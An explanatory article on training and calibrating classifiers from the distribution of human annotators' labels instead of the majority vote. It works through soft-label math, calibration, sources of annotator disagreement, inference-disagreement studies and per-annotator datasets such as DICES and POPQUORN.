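# Learning from the distribution of human labels instead of the majority vote

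## What a majority vote keeps and what it discards

In many supervised learning tasks, people supply the labels that a model learns to predict. An annotator reads a comment or looks at an image and picks a label from a fixed list. Because any annotator can make mistakes, dataset builders often ask several people to label the same item. When the answers differ, they usually keep only the most common one, called the majority label. Learning from the human label distribution instead means keeping the proportion of annotators who chose each label, and training or adjusting the model so that its predictions match those proportions. The choice matters most where people disagree for reasons other than carelessness, for example about how offensive a remark is or whether one sentence implies another.

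### One comment, five annotators

Suppose five annotators grade an abusive comment as mild, moderate or severe. Three choose "moderate" and two choose "severe". Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, a study of cyberbullying on Instagram, use this case to explain what voting costs. A dataset can store the five answers in several formats:

| Format | Entry for this comment | What goes missing |
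|---|---|---|
| Majority label | moderate | Both votes for "severe", and any difference from a comment on which all five chose "moderate" |
| Soft label | mild 0%, moderate 60%, severe 40% | Who gave which answer, and whether five people answered or five hundred |
| Per-annotator labels | A moderate, B severe, C moderate, D moderate, E severe | Nothing from the five answers |

The per-annotator labels determine the soft label, which determines the majority label. But the majority label doesn't determine the share of annotators who chose each label, and those shares don't determine each annotator's answer.

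Five annotators rated the severity of each comment in the Instagram data, and they usually disagreed. Of the 9,553 comments that Bisharat and colleagues used for their main comparisons, 4.1% received the same label from all five annotators and 28.6% split three to two. For another 20.4%, the "majority" label had no more than two of the five votes. Another 1,757 comments had a tie for first place and so no majority label, and the team left them out of every comparison that needed one. Severity is a contested judgment, and a task such as spotting birds in photographs would produce far fewer splits.

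### What a classifier learns from each target

A classifier is a model that sorts items into a fixed set of labels. For each item, most modern classifiers output probabilities q₁, q₂, …, one per label, which sum to one. Training moves these towards target probabilities p₁, p₂, …. For the comment above, the soft label sets p to 0.6 for "moderate" and 0.4 for "severe". The majority label is also a target, with probability 1 on "moderate" and 0 elsewhere, which is why practitioners also call it a hard label.

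Three quantities describe how target and prediction relate. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

It is zero when all the probability sits on one label. For the 60/40 split it is 0.673 (with natural logarithms), and for three equally popular labels it would be 1.099. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers, the number that training tries to make small:

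H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

KL divergence measures how far the prediction is from the target:

D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Now replace log qₖ in the cross-entropy with log pₖ − log(pₖ/qₖ). The sum splits in two:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first term does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The second term is never negative, which follows from the fact that log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = qₖ/pₖ, multiplying by pₖ and summing over the labels that at least one annotator chose gives −D(p‖q) ≤ Σₖ qₖ − Σₖ pₖ ≤ 0, with equality only when qₖ = pₖ for every label. So the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target, whatever the target is.

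For the example comment, the two targets pull in opposite directions:

| Prediction (moderate / severe) | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label | KL divergence from the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0.511 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.223 | 0.778 | 0.105 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.105 | 0.984 | 0.311 |
| 98 / 2 | 0.020 | 1.577 | 0.904 |
| 100 / 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

With the majority label, the prediction that matches the annotators has 25 times the loss of the 98/2 prediction, and the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches certainty. With the soft label, certainty is the worst possible prediction. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators have good reasons to differ, their distribution is the correct target, and soft labels are more than a useful training technique.

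KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Between the 60/40 target and the 98/2 prediction, it is 0.90 in the order above and 0.42 with the two swapped. Both versions reach zero only when the prediction matches the target. Singh and colleagues state that the swapped version is lowest when the prediction collapses onto the top label, but this is wrong for a model that can output any distribution. The order matters when the model cannot match the target and must approximate it.

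### Why more annotators can make the probabilities worse

The table covers one comment, but a model trains on thousands, many of which it cannot tell apart. If 60% of the wider population would label each comment in a large group of similar ones "moderate", and five randomly chosen annotators label each comment, the binomial formula shows that "moderate" wins the vote on about 68% of them. A model that cannot distinguish these comments and is trained on the majority labels does best by predicting "moderate" with 68% probability. That figure rises to about 93% with 51 annotators per comment and about 98% with 101. A project that pays for more annotators and then takes a vote therefore moves its model further from what people think, while soft labels average out to 60% at any panel size.

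*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes a simple model with two labels, in which every annotator answers at random with odds set by the same linear score. A classifier trained on all the labels recovers the score at its true size. A classifier trained on majority labels recovers the right direction but inflates the score by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of annotators. Its probabilities are therefore calibrated to the chance that a panel's majority picks a given label, rather than the chance that one annotator does.

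A majority vote preserves information about the classifier's direction, which determines the top label. Cheng and colleagues show that when the assumed link between score and answer is wrong, or annotators differ in reliability, extra labels per item stop making the all-labels classifier's direction more precise, while the majority-label classifier keeps improving slowly. This result supports majority voting when one needs only the top label and has no good model of how annotators answer, but not when one needs the probabilities.

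### Calibrated to whom?

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Take every item to which it gives a top probability of c. The top label should be right for a fraction c of them:

Pr(Y = top label | top probability = c) = c

The formula doesn't define Y, which could be the majority label or the answer of one annotator picked at random. On items where annotators disagree, a model that satisfies the formula under one definition will generally not satisfy it under the other.

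A model that outputs the annotators' exact shares for every item gives "moderate" 60% when three of five annotators chose that label for a comment. Its top choice always matches the majority label, so scoring against that label makes the model look seriously underconfident, even though a randomly picked annotator would agree with it exactly 60% of the time. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) tested such a model on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other. The paper used the standard measure, expected calibration error, which averages the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy against the majority label. The model that output the exact shares had an error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had an error of 0.14 and so appeared better calibrated.

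The same choice comes back when engineers repair a model's confidence. The most common repair is temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score zₖ for each label and then turns the scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number T beforehand:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the predictions, and a value below 1 sharpens them. At T = 2, a 98/2 prediction becomes 87.5/12.5. Engineers pick the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out items, normally measured against majority labels.

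In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset to test the effect of calibrating to majority labels. In one of its three clusters, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label was always the first. Fitting the temperature T to majority labels gave 0.62, which sharpened the predictions. Calibration error against the majority label fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while error against the annotators' label shares rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The dataset is contrived, and real networks are often so overconfident that fitting T to majority labels still correctly softens their predictions. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 50 human labels each, the best T for one network was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the annotators' shares. Both values soften the predictions, but the one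 fitted to majority labels softens them far too little.

Rescaling also applies the same temperature to every item, so it cannot separate items that the model scored the same. If the model gives 98% both to a comment whose annotators all agreed and to one whose annotators split three to two, both scores become 87.5%.

### Where disagreement comes from

A 60/40 soft label looks the same whatever caused the annotators to disagree, and not every cause belongs in the training target. Most taxonomies of disagreement include some version of error, ambiguity in the item, and real differences between people.

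In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow a model from survey research and write each label as the sum of the item's true value and terms for the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies and the circumstances of the moment. The last term covers plain error, as when an annotator who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth marks the claim true on Monday but false on Tuesday because of tiredness. The difficulty term covers ambiguity. For example, careful readers of "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" can differ over whether the bird or the cage can talk.

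Consistent differences between annotators are hard to interpret because they can reflect either error or opinion. In one of Chew and colleagues' examples, an annotator without medical knowledge always rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, which is a mistake. An annotator who consistently grades insults as severe produces the same pattern in the data but may be reporting a considered view. The framework therefore has two versions. One assumes a single true value per item, and the other, for tasks such as hate speech, assumes a separate true value for each annotator. Choosing between them is a large part of deciding whether to keep the disagreement.

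Annotators can also disagree because their instructions are incomplete. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". Annotators who must mark "Berlin" as a place or an organisation will split unless the instructions explain how to treat a city that stands for a government. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) attributes ambiguity entirely to the instructions and proposes rewriting them. That works for the Berlin example but does little for the talking bird.

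How labels are stored limits what researchers can later learn about why annotators disagreed. If each label is linked to its annotator, researchers can compare that person's answers across items and find lasting tendencies. To identify momentary slips, they also need the same person to label the same item twice.

### How the idea developed

Work on disagreeing annotators goes back at least to 1979, when Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rates to recover one true answer per item. The argument for giving up the one true answer developed much later. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) described asking crowds of 10 to 15 people which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. Everyone agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. A sentence about using DDT against typhus-carrying insects while antibiotics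 were scarce split the crowd between "treats" and "prevents". Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal", and named their approach crowd truth. They stored the vote counts for each sentence and used them to compute a score for every relation, which replaced the yes-or-no label in training and evaluation. They also argued that ever more detailed guidelines increase agreement without improving quality. For example, one set of rules led to the label "located in the capital" for a person who, on a natural reading, had just left it.

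Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, developed this idea into a programme called data perspectivism. In its weak form, researchers gather many opinions but may still settle on one label. In its strong form, they keep every label through training and evaluation. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues extended the argument to medical diagnosis, which people tend to think of as objective. They acknowledged that the approach requires more annotators and unusual training methods, and leaves no single answer key to test against.

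Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, found the same phenomenon under different names in language processing, computer vision and human–computer interaction, and proposed calling it "human label variation" in all three. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. The term excludes attention slips, which Plank counts as errors. Plank considers the majority label fine for questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, such as whether "learn" is a verb.

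### Three ways to keep the split

Soft-label training replaces the majority label with the observed shares, 60/40 in the example, and needs only the vote counts. An annotator-specific model predicts each person's answer, so it requires a record of who gave which label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) takes this approach, treating each annotator's labels as a separate task. Calibration after training leaves the model unchanged and fits a small function, such as temperature scaling, to its outputs. On the Instagram comments, Bisharat and colleagues got most of the improvement this way, and retraining on soft labels added only a little more.

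## Deciding whether disagreement should be kept

When annotators disagree, a project can try to find out what the disagreement means by asking more people, making the question clearer, or asking the annotators to defend their answers. Researchers have tried all three on natural language inference, a task in which an annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The task seems to have right answers, and the builders of its main datasets treated it that way.

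### Asking more people

Five votes are weak evidence about any one item. If 90% of people would pick the same label, at least two of five randomly chosen annotators will still pick another one about 8% of the time, so a large dataset holds many splits that are accidents of sampling. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) lists sentence pairs that five people labelled first and 100 people labelled later. Two of these pairs first received three votes for entailment and two for neutral, but only the second reflected real disagreement. In the first, the premise reports that 58% of a hospital company's beds lie empty, and the hypothesis repeats this and adds "said the report". Of the 100 later annotators, 97 chose entailment. In the second, someone calls a thing absurd and "Sir James nodded again", and the hypothesis is that Sir James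 thinks it's absurd. Here 63 chose entailment and 35 chose neutral.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which includes 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from two older datasets, SNLI (built on photo captions) and MNLI (built on fiction, letters, phone calls and other text). The new majority label differed from the original on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. A separate panel of 100 people then labeled 200 pairs from each dataset. The KL divergence between the two panels' label shares was about 0.04, whereas guessing one third for every label gives 0.55 on the SNLI pairs and 0.36 on the MNLI pairs. The majority label was less stable than the shares, with the two panels agreeing on it for 94% of the SNLI pairs and only 86% of the MNLI pairs.

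These figures overstate how contested inference is in general, because Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The changed labels make up about 4% and 5% of the full sets from which they drew the pairs. Choi (2026) repeats this warning in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* Choi also found that words such as "not", "every" and "most", which make inference harder in theory, explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement in ChaosNLI. Searching for such words is therefore a poor way to find disputed pairs.

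The split between labels can be stable across panels and still be meaningless. If a tenth of annotators click at random, they will make up about a tenth of every large panel, and each label's share will stay about the same. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) built a test that can separate random error from different interpretations. They took 100 premise-hypothesis pairs from each of five inference datasets and showed every pair to 50 people, who moved a slider from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After they removed unreliable annotators and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each person's ratings so that a habit of using only the ends of the slider wouldn't look like disagreement.

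The ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve if everyone shares one answer and differs only through noise, and two clusters if people hold two different readings. The single curve should be wider for harder pairs. For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use one or more. They then compared how much probability each model gave to the ten unseen ratings. A cluster that appeared in the fitted ratings only by chance would predict the unseen ones badly.

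Where the two models differed, the one with extra clusters nearly always predicted the unseen ratings better. In 20% of the pairs, a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. In one of these, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Most pairs had a single cluster, so one label or an average is a fair summary of them. The 20% may be too low, because the researchers had dropped 14 annotators whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's, and the ratings of someone who consistently holds a minority reading would also correlate poorly.

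### Making the question clearer

Disagreement grew when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave people more context, which suggests that people don't disagree only because isolated sentences leave too much out. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people were asked about two words alone, 0.41 for sentences containing those words, and 0.56 when the premise was a whole paragraph. Longer reading may tire people, but tiredness should spread the ratings out without splitting them into clusters. It therefore doesn't seem to explain the change from words to sentences, where the advantage of the several-cluster model also rose, from 0.11 to 0.21. Tiredness could account for the last rise in variance, because the advantage stayed level at 0.22 for paragraphs.

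Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same five people judge 225 SNLI pairs twice, first from the photo's caption and later from the photo itself. A photo shows many details that its caption omits, yet disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85. With five annotators, one changed vote can raise or lower a pair's disagreement, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. When judging from the caption, they averaged 4.7 on pairs that split three to two and 5.4 on unanimous pairs, so most of those who disagreed weren't guessing.

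Better instructions can reduce disagreement that the instructions caused. Jiang and de Marneffe sort the sources of disagreement into ten kinds under three headings: uncertain sentence meaning, gaps in the guidelines and annotators' habits. In one example of a guideline gap, the premise says that Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal Prime Minister and the hypothesis says that her husband did. Of the 100 annotators, 24 chose entailment, 45 neutral and 31 contradiction. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same term of office and neutral if they don't, and one line in the guidelines would settle which to assume. Such a line wouldn't help with the hypothesis "It doesn't hold many people" about a venue that squeezed in 40,000, because any rule for what counts as "many" would be arbitrary.

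Projects can measure how much of their disagreement clearer guidelines would remove by revising the guidelines and checking agreement again. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Its annotators labelled several sets of texts, and the team rewrote the guidelines between sets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.018 on the first set to 0.454 on the third. If the team had stopped after the first set, it would have mistaken confusion for differences of opinion.

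It is harder to show that the guidelines are now good enough. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a sensible routine of trying about 50 items, fixing the gaps that come up, then having five people label each item and treating the remaining disagreement as real. The paper supports the last step by reporting that all five annotators gave different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence because an unclear rule usually has two readings, so it would rarely produce five different labels. The sentence about what "Berlin decided", for example, would split annotators into two groups however badly the instructions were written.

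### Asking for opinions or applying a policy

Instructions can raise agreement by explaining the question or by telling people what to answer. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.20 in the group asked for its personal view, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines.

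Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive, because it surveys what annotators believe, and the second prescriptive, because it asks annotators to apply a single written belief, as a company does when it trains a model to enforce its content policy. The second group may have differed just as much about hate speech, since the jump to 0.78 shows only that its members could set their differences aside. So checking whether disagreement survives clearer instructions is a good test only when the new instructions clarify the question and leave the judgment to the annotator.

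Annotators in the third group, who were given a short definition, disagreed about as much as people giving their own views, and the two groups didn't differ systematically on which posts divided them. A short definition therefore can't be relied on to work as a policy. Taking a majority vote of such annotations, as is ordinary practice, produces labels that neither apply the definition consistently nor record the spread of opinion.

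In a prescriptive project, a split vote means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, but the majority isn't necessarily right. *Beyond the Keyword* (2026) describes 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety that two people labelled using a written codebook. Two reviewers then checked every post against the codebook. They rejected both labels for 16% of the posts on which the annotators had disagreed, and changed the label for 23.5% of the posts on which the annotators had agreed. The reviewers worked from one another's proposals, which may have influenced their decisions, but the result still shows that annotators can agree on a label that doesn't follow the codebook. A project that enforces a policy needs one label per item, and checking each item against the policy is a better way to choose that label than counting votes.

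### Asking annotators to defend their answers

A descriptive project has no rulebook to check labels against, but annotators can reconsider the labels they gave. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses this to find errors in two rounds. First, four annotators labelled 500 pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label per pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, producing 1,933 labels with explanations. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgments in total. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation.

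One premise says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit. One chose entailment and one chose contradiction, and both later rejected their own explanations. Two colleagues accepted the explanation for contradiction, so other people may judge an answer less strictly than the person who gave it.

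| Labels that remain | Labels with explanations | Different labels per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those their own author upheld | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three upheld | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Annotators upheld 88.6% of the explanations they had written. Under the error rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (about 15%) were mistakes. Removing them raised agreement considerably but still left an average of 1.5 labels per pair, so natural language inference data contain both errors and defensible disagreement.

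Asking annotators to reconsider their answers has two weaknesses. First, people may withdraw an answer because others outnumber them. In *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, trainee annotators' agreement with a reference rose from 65% to 92% after they had seen the reference, and the paper warns against treating the 92% as independent agreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues hid annotators' names and showed no answer key, but an annotator could still see that everyone else had chosen a different answer. Second, people stand by stable misconceptions, so the annotator who wrongly rejects the claim about vitamin D and fractures would reject it again a month later.

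Having annotators explain their labels and then review the explanations is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of annotator time per pair. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) therefore used language models to write and score the explanations. The models produced explanations for nearly three labels per pair on average, compared with 1.76 for the four people. After weak explanations were filtered out using the models' scores, the remaining label shares were closer to those of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators. The method can therefore filter out implausible labels with little human work, but it can't replace the second round entirely, because a model's score for an explanation isn't evidence that the annotator would stand by it.

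Annotators' explanations also show that clearer guidelines could resolve some disagreements. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the VariErr explanations by type of reasoning and found annotators who gave similar reasons for different labels. For example, two people might both point out that the premise never mentions something, but one chooses neutral and the other contradiction. They understand the sentences the same way but disagree about what the labels mean, so a rule could settle the matter. Annotators also had consistent labeling habits, with one choosing neutral nearly 60% of the time and another 44%.

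Chew and colleagues used the second-round judgments to test whether the variation comes from the sentences or the people. Their statistical model divides the variation in whether a judge accepts an explanation into parts for the item, the judge, the writer and the pairing of writer and judge. If items account for nearly all of it, some sentences are hard for everybody, and the project should clarify them and aim for one answer. If people and pairings dominate, the project should keep the disagreement. In VariErr the variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for writers. They conclude that VariErr is closer to the second case. The figures look more mixed than that, since items matter nearly as much as judges. The judge variance also partly measures how lenient each person is, and it is estimated from four people. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators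 may keep agreeing because they share a shortcut or the same training.

Outside natural language inference, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI responses. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error.

### The case for one label

One advantage of majority voting is that it resists careless labeling. If a tenth of annotators pick at random among three labels, an item on which everyone else agrees gets a soft label of about 93/3/3, while the vote returns the right answer. Carelessness is common among paid crowd workers. In Nie and colleagues' project, 39.9% failed an entry test of five easy inference questions. But a project can screen out careless annotators. Nie and colleagues mixed in questions with near-unanimous answers and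 blocked anyone who got too many wrong. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends qualification tasks or checking whether each annotator's own answers are consistent, because removing people for disagreeing with others also removes minority opinions.

Annotators can keep disagreeing about a question that has only one correct answer. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an inference task built on sentences such as "I started the book", where the reader has to supply the missing activity. Annotators disagreed because they found it hard to imagine another scenario, and typically only one label was correct. A model trained on the distribution of those labels would learn how often people fail to think of the alternative. The majority label is a better training target here, and a label checked by an expert is better than either.

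One objection to keeping disagreement is that some systems have to make a single decision. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that a fact-checking system must either block a statement or let it through. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski would pass the uncertainty on, so that the system using the prediction can decide how to treat it. This answers the objection, because anyone who has the distribution can still make a single decision, and can take into account how harmful each mistake would be.

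### Deciding from the distribution

Take the Instagram comment that three annotators called moderate and two called severe. Suppose a platform flags severe comments for removal, and that missing one costs five times as much as a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the comment is severe. Flagging it costs 1 if it isn't severe, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Leaving it up costs 5 if it is, so the expected cost is 5p. Flagging is cheaper when

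1 − p < 5p, that is, when p > 1/6

In general, the threshold for "severe" is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss. A majority vote between "severe" and "not severe" sets the threshold at one half, which is right only when both mistakes are equally harmful.

| Annotators who said "severe" | Expected cost of leaving it up | Expected cost of flagging | Cheaper action | Majority vote |
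|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 1.0 | leave | leave |
| 1 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | flag | leave |
| 2 of 5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | flag | leave |
| 3 of 5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | flag | flag |

The table treats the share of votes as the probability that a comment is severe. This is right if "severe" means that a randomly chosen reader would find the comment severe, although five votes give only a rough estimate of that probability. If the platform has a written definition that each comment either meets or doesn't, the votes are evidence of whether the comment meets it, and the probability is calculated differently. Suppose each annotator independently applies the definition correctly 80% of the time, and half of all comments meet it. If one of five annotators votes "severe", the probability is only 1.5%, and the platform should leave the comment up. If two do, the probability is 20%, which is above 1/6, and the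 platform should flag it. The two meanings of "severe" therefore lead to different decisions when there is one such vote, but under both, the platform should flag a comment with two, which the majority vote would leave up.

Lowering the threshold on a model trained with majority labels doesn't reliably fix this, because the vote has already distorted the model's probabilities. With panels of 51, the model gives a probability of about 7% to a group of similar comments that 40% of people would call severe. A platform that applies the 1/6 rule would then leave them all up, with an expected loss of 2.0 per comment, compared with 0.6 if it removed them.

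## Collecting and releasing each annotator's labels

A platform can choose a threshold such as 1/6 only if its dataset still includes the annotators' votes, and many published datasets include only the majority label. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of release: majority labels, soft labels, per-annotator labels, and per-annotator labels with facts about the annotators such as age and race.

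Soft-label training and calibration after training need only the vote counts, but an annotator-specific model needs a consistent identifier for each person and many labels from each. Having many labels per item doesn't guarantee many per person. Two datasets that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed have similar numbers of labels per item, about three for hate speech and four for sentiment. But 18 people each gave about 4,800 hate speech labels, while 1,481 people each gave 40 sentiment labels. A model can learn the habits of the 18 in detail, though they are a tiny sample of the public. The 1,481 are a much better sample, but 40 labels are too few to learn much about any one of them.

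### One conversation, two records

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, published each annotator's safety labels for chatbot conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe answers. In the smaller of its two sets, DICES-350, 123 annotators in the US each labelled all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations with "yes", "no" or "unsure". One "yes" makes an annotator's overall label for a conversation "unsafe". If there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the label is "unsure", and otherwise it is "safe". The researchers excluded 19 annotators they judged unreliable from their analysis, leaving 104.

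In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answers that it will be there when the person returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report how the 104 annotators labelled it. An aggregated record needs one row:

| Conversation | Majority label | Unsafe | Unsure | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
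| Lynching tree | unsafe | 61 | 8 | 35 |

The per-annotator record needs 104 rows. The four rows below are invented, but their columns follow DICES-350, minus the columns for misinformation, politics and policy.

| Annotator | Gender | Race | Age group | Seconds taken | Harmful content | Unfair bias | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A017 | woman | Black | Gen Z | 95 | no | yes | unsafe |
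| A042 | man | White | Millennial | 130 | no | no | safe |
| A063 | woman | Latine | Gen X or older | 148 | yes | yes | unsafe |
| A088 | man | Asian | Gen Z | 21 | unsure | no | unsure |

The longer record allows several analyses that the single row doesn't:

- Comparing groups. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators.
- Reweighting the panel to match a population. If 60% of the panel were White and 13% Black, roughly as in the US, and each group answered as it did here, 48% would call the conversation unsafe instead of 59%.
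- Measuring whether a group has a view of its own. *GRASP* (2023) divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with everyone else.
- Combining one person's answers to different questions. If three annotators object for three different reasons, all three call the conversation unsafe, yet "no" wins the vote on every question. Vote counts for each question can't reveal this.
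- Checking individuals. Researchers can look for people who answer implausibly fast or always give the same answer, and recompute the labels without them.
- Training an annotator-specific model.

The majority label "unsafe" doesn't show the gap between Black and White annotators. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black annotators were more sensitive to the topic because of the history of racist violence in the US. But 64% of the other 56 annotators, who were Asian, Latine or multiracial, also called the conversation unsafe, so the White annotators stand out more than the Black ones. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and such gaps are probably not typical. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) reanalysed the DICES answers about unfair bias and found little division into opposing camps on most conversations.

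Homan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the two DICES sets, which total 1,340 conversations, to separate the conversation's influence on the labels from the annotator's. Race and gender interacted, most strongly for South Asian and East Asian women, so comparing annotators by race alone or gender alone would miss some of the differences between them.

A safety expert also labelled every conversation in DICES-350, and five other experts checked each label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. If the dataset contained only the crowd's majority label, users could not tell that 30% from the other conversations labelled safe. The separate labels show how many annotators agreed with the expert on each conversation, and who they were.

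### The main public datasets

The larger DICES set, DICES-990, has fewer labels per conversation but covers both the US and India. Its separate labels have also been useful beyond safety testing. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate people's answers, turned them into 27,748 questions with known answers from groups of people.

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, built POPQUORN with 1,484 annotators who match the US population in sex, age and race. Two of its four tasks ask for subjective ratings of how offensive a Reddit comment is and how polite an email is. On a five-point scale, Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did. The comments' existing offensiveness scores, from an older dataset, had a correlation of 0.66 with the White annotators' ratings and only about 0.4 with those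 of Black or Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that mostly White people had labelled the older dataset. Part of the gap in correlations would appear even if the groups agreed, because each comment has only about nine labels. Several come from White annotators and about one from a Black annotator, so the Black average is noisier, which lowers its correlation with the older scores.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments in English. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. The annotators also completed a questionnaire measuring moral concerns such as care, authority and purity. On the most disputed comments, the majority in four regions chose "offensive" and the majority in the other four did not, so the label would depend on where a project recruits. But a majority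 among as few as three people is unreliable, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

D3CODE also shows why a dataset should record when annotators can't answer. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" for 6% of comments, and people in Sub-Saharan Africa for 2%, so deleting those answers removes more data from some regions than from others.

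For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. A shared identifier links each rating to the person's demographics, their own description of their values and the instructions they would give an AI system. Participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has only one annotator. Researchers can therefore use PRISM to model an individual's preferences but not to get a soft label for a response. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, still relied on PRISM because few datasets have the necessary features.

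In later releases, more people judge each item. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, introduced DIVE, in which annotators rate how harmful AI-generated images are to them and, separately, to others. They recruited similar numbers of annotators from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had the same 100 people rate how harmful 150 AI prompts are. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, in which people in five countries choose the best of four AI responses.

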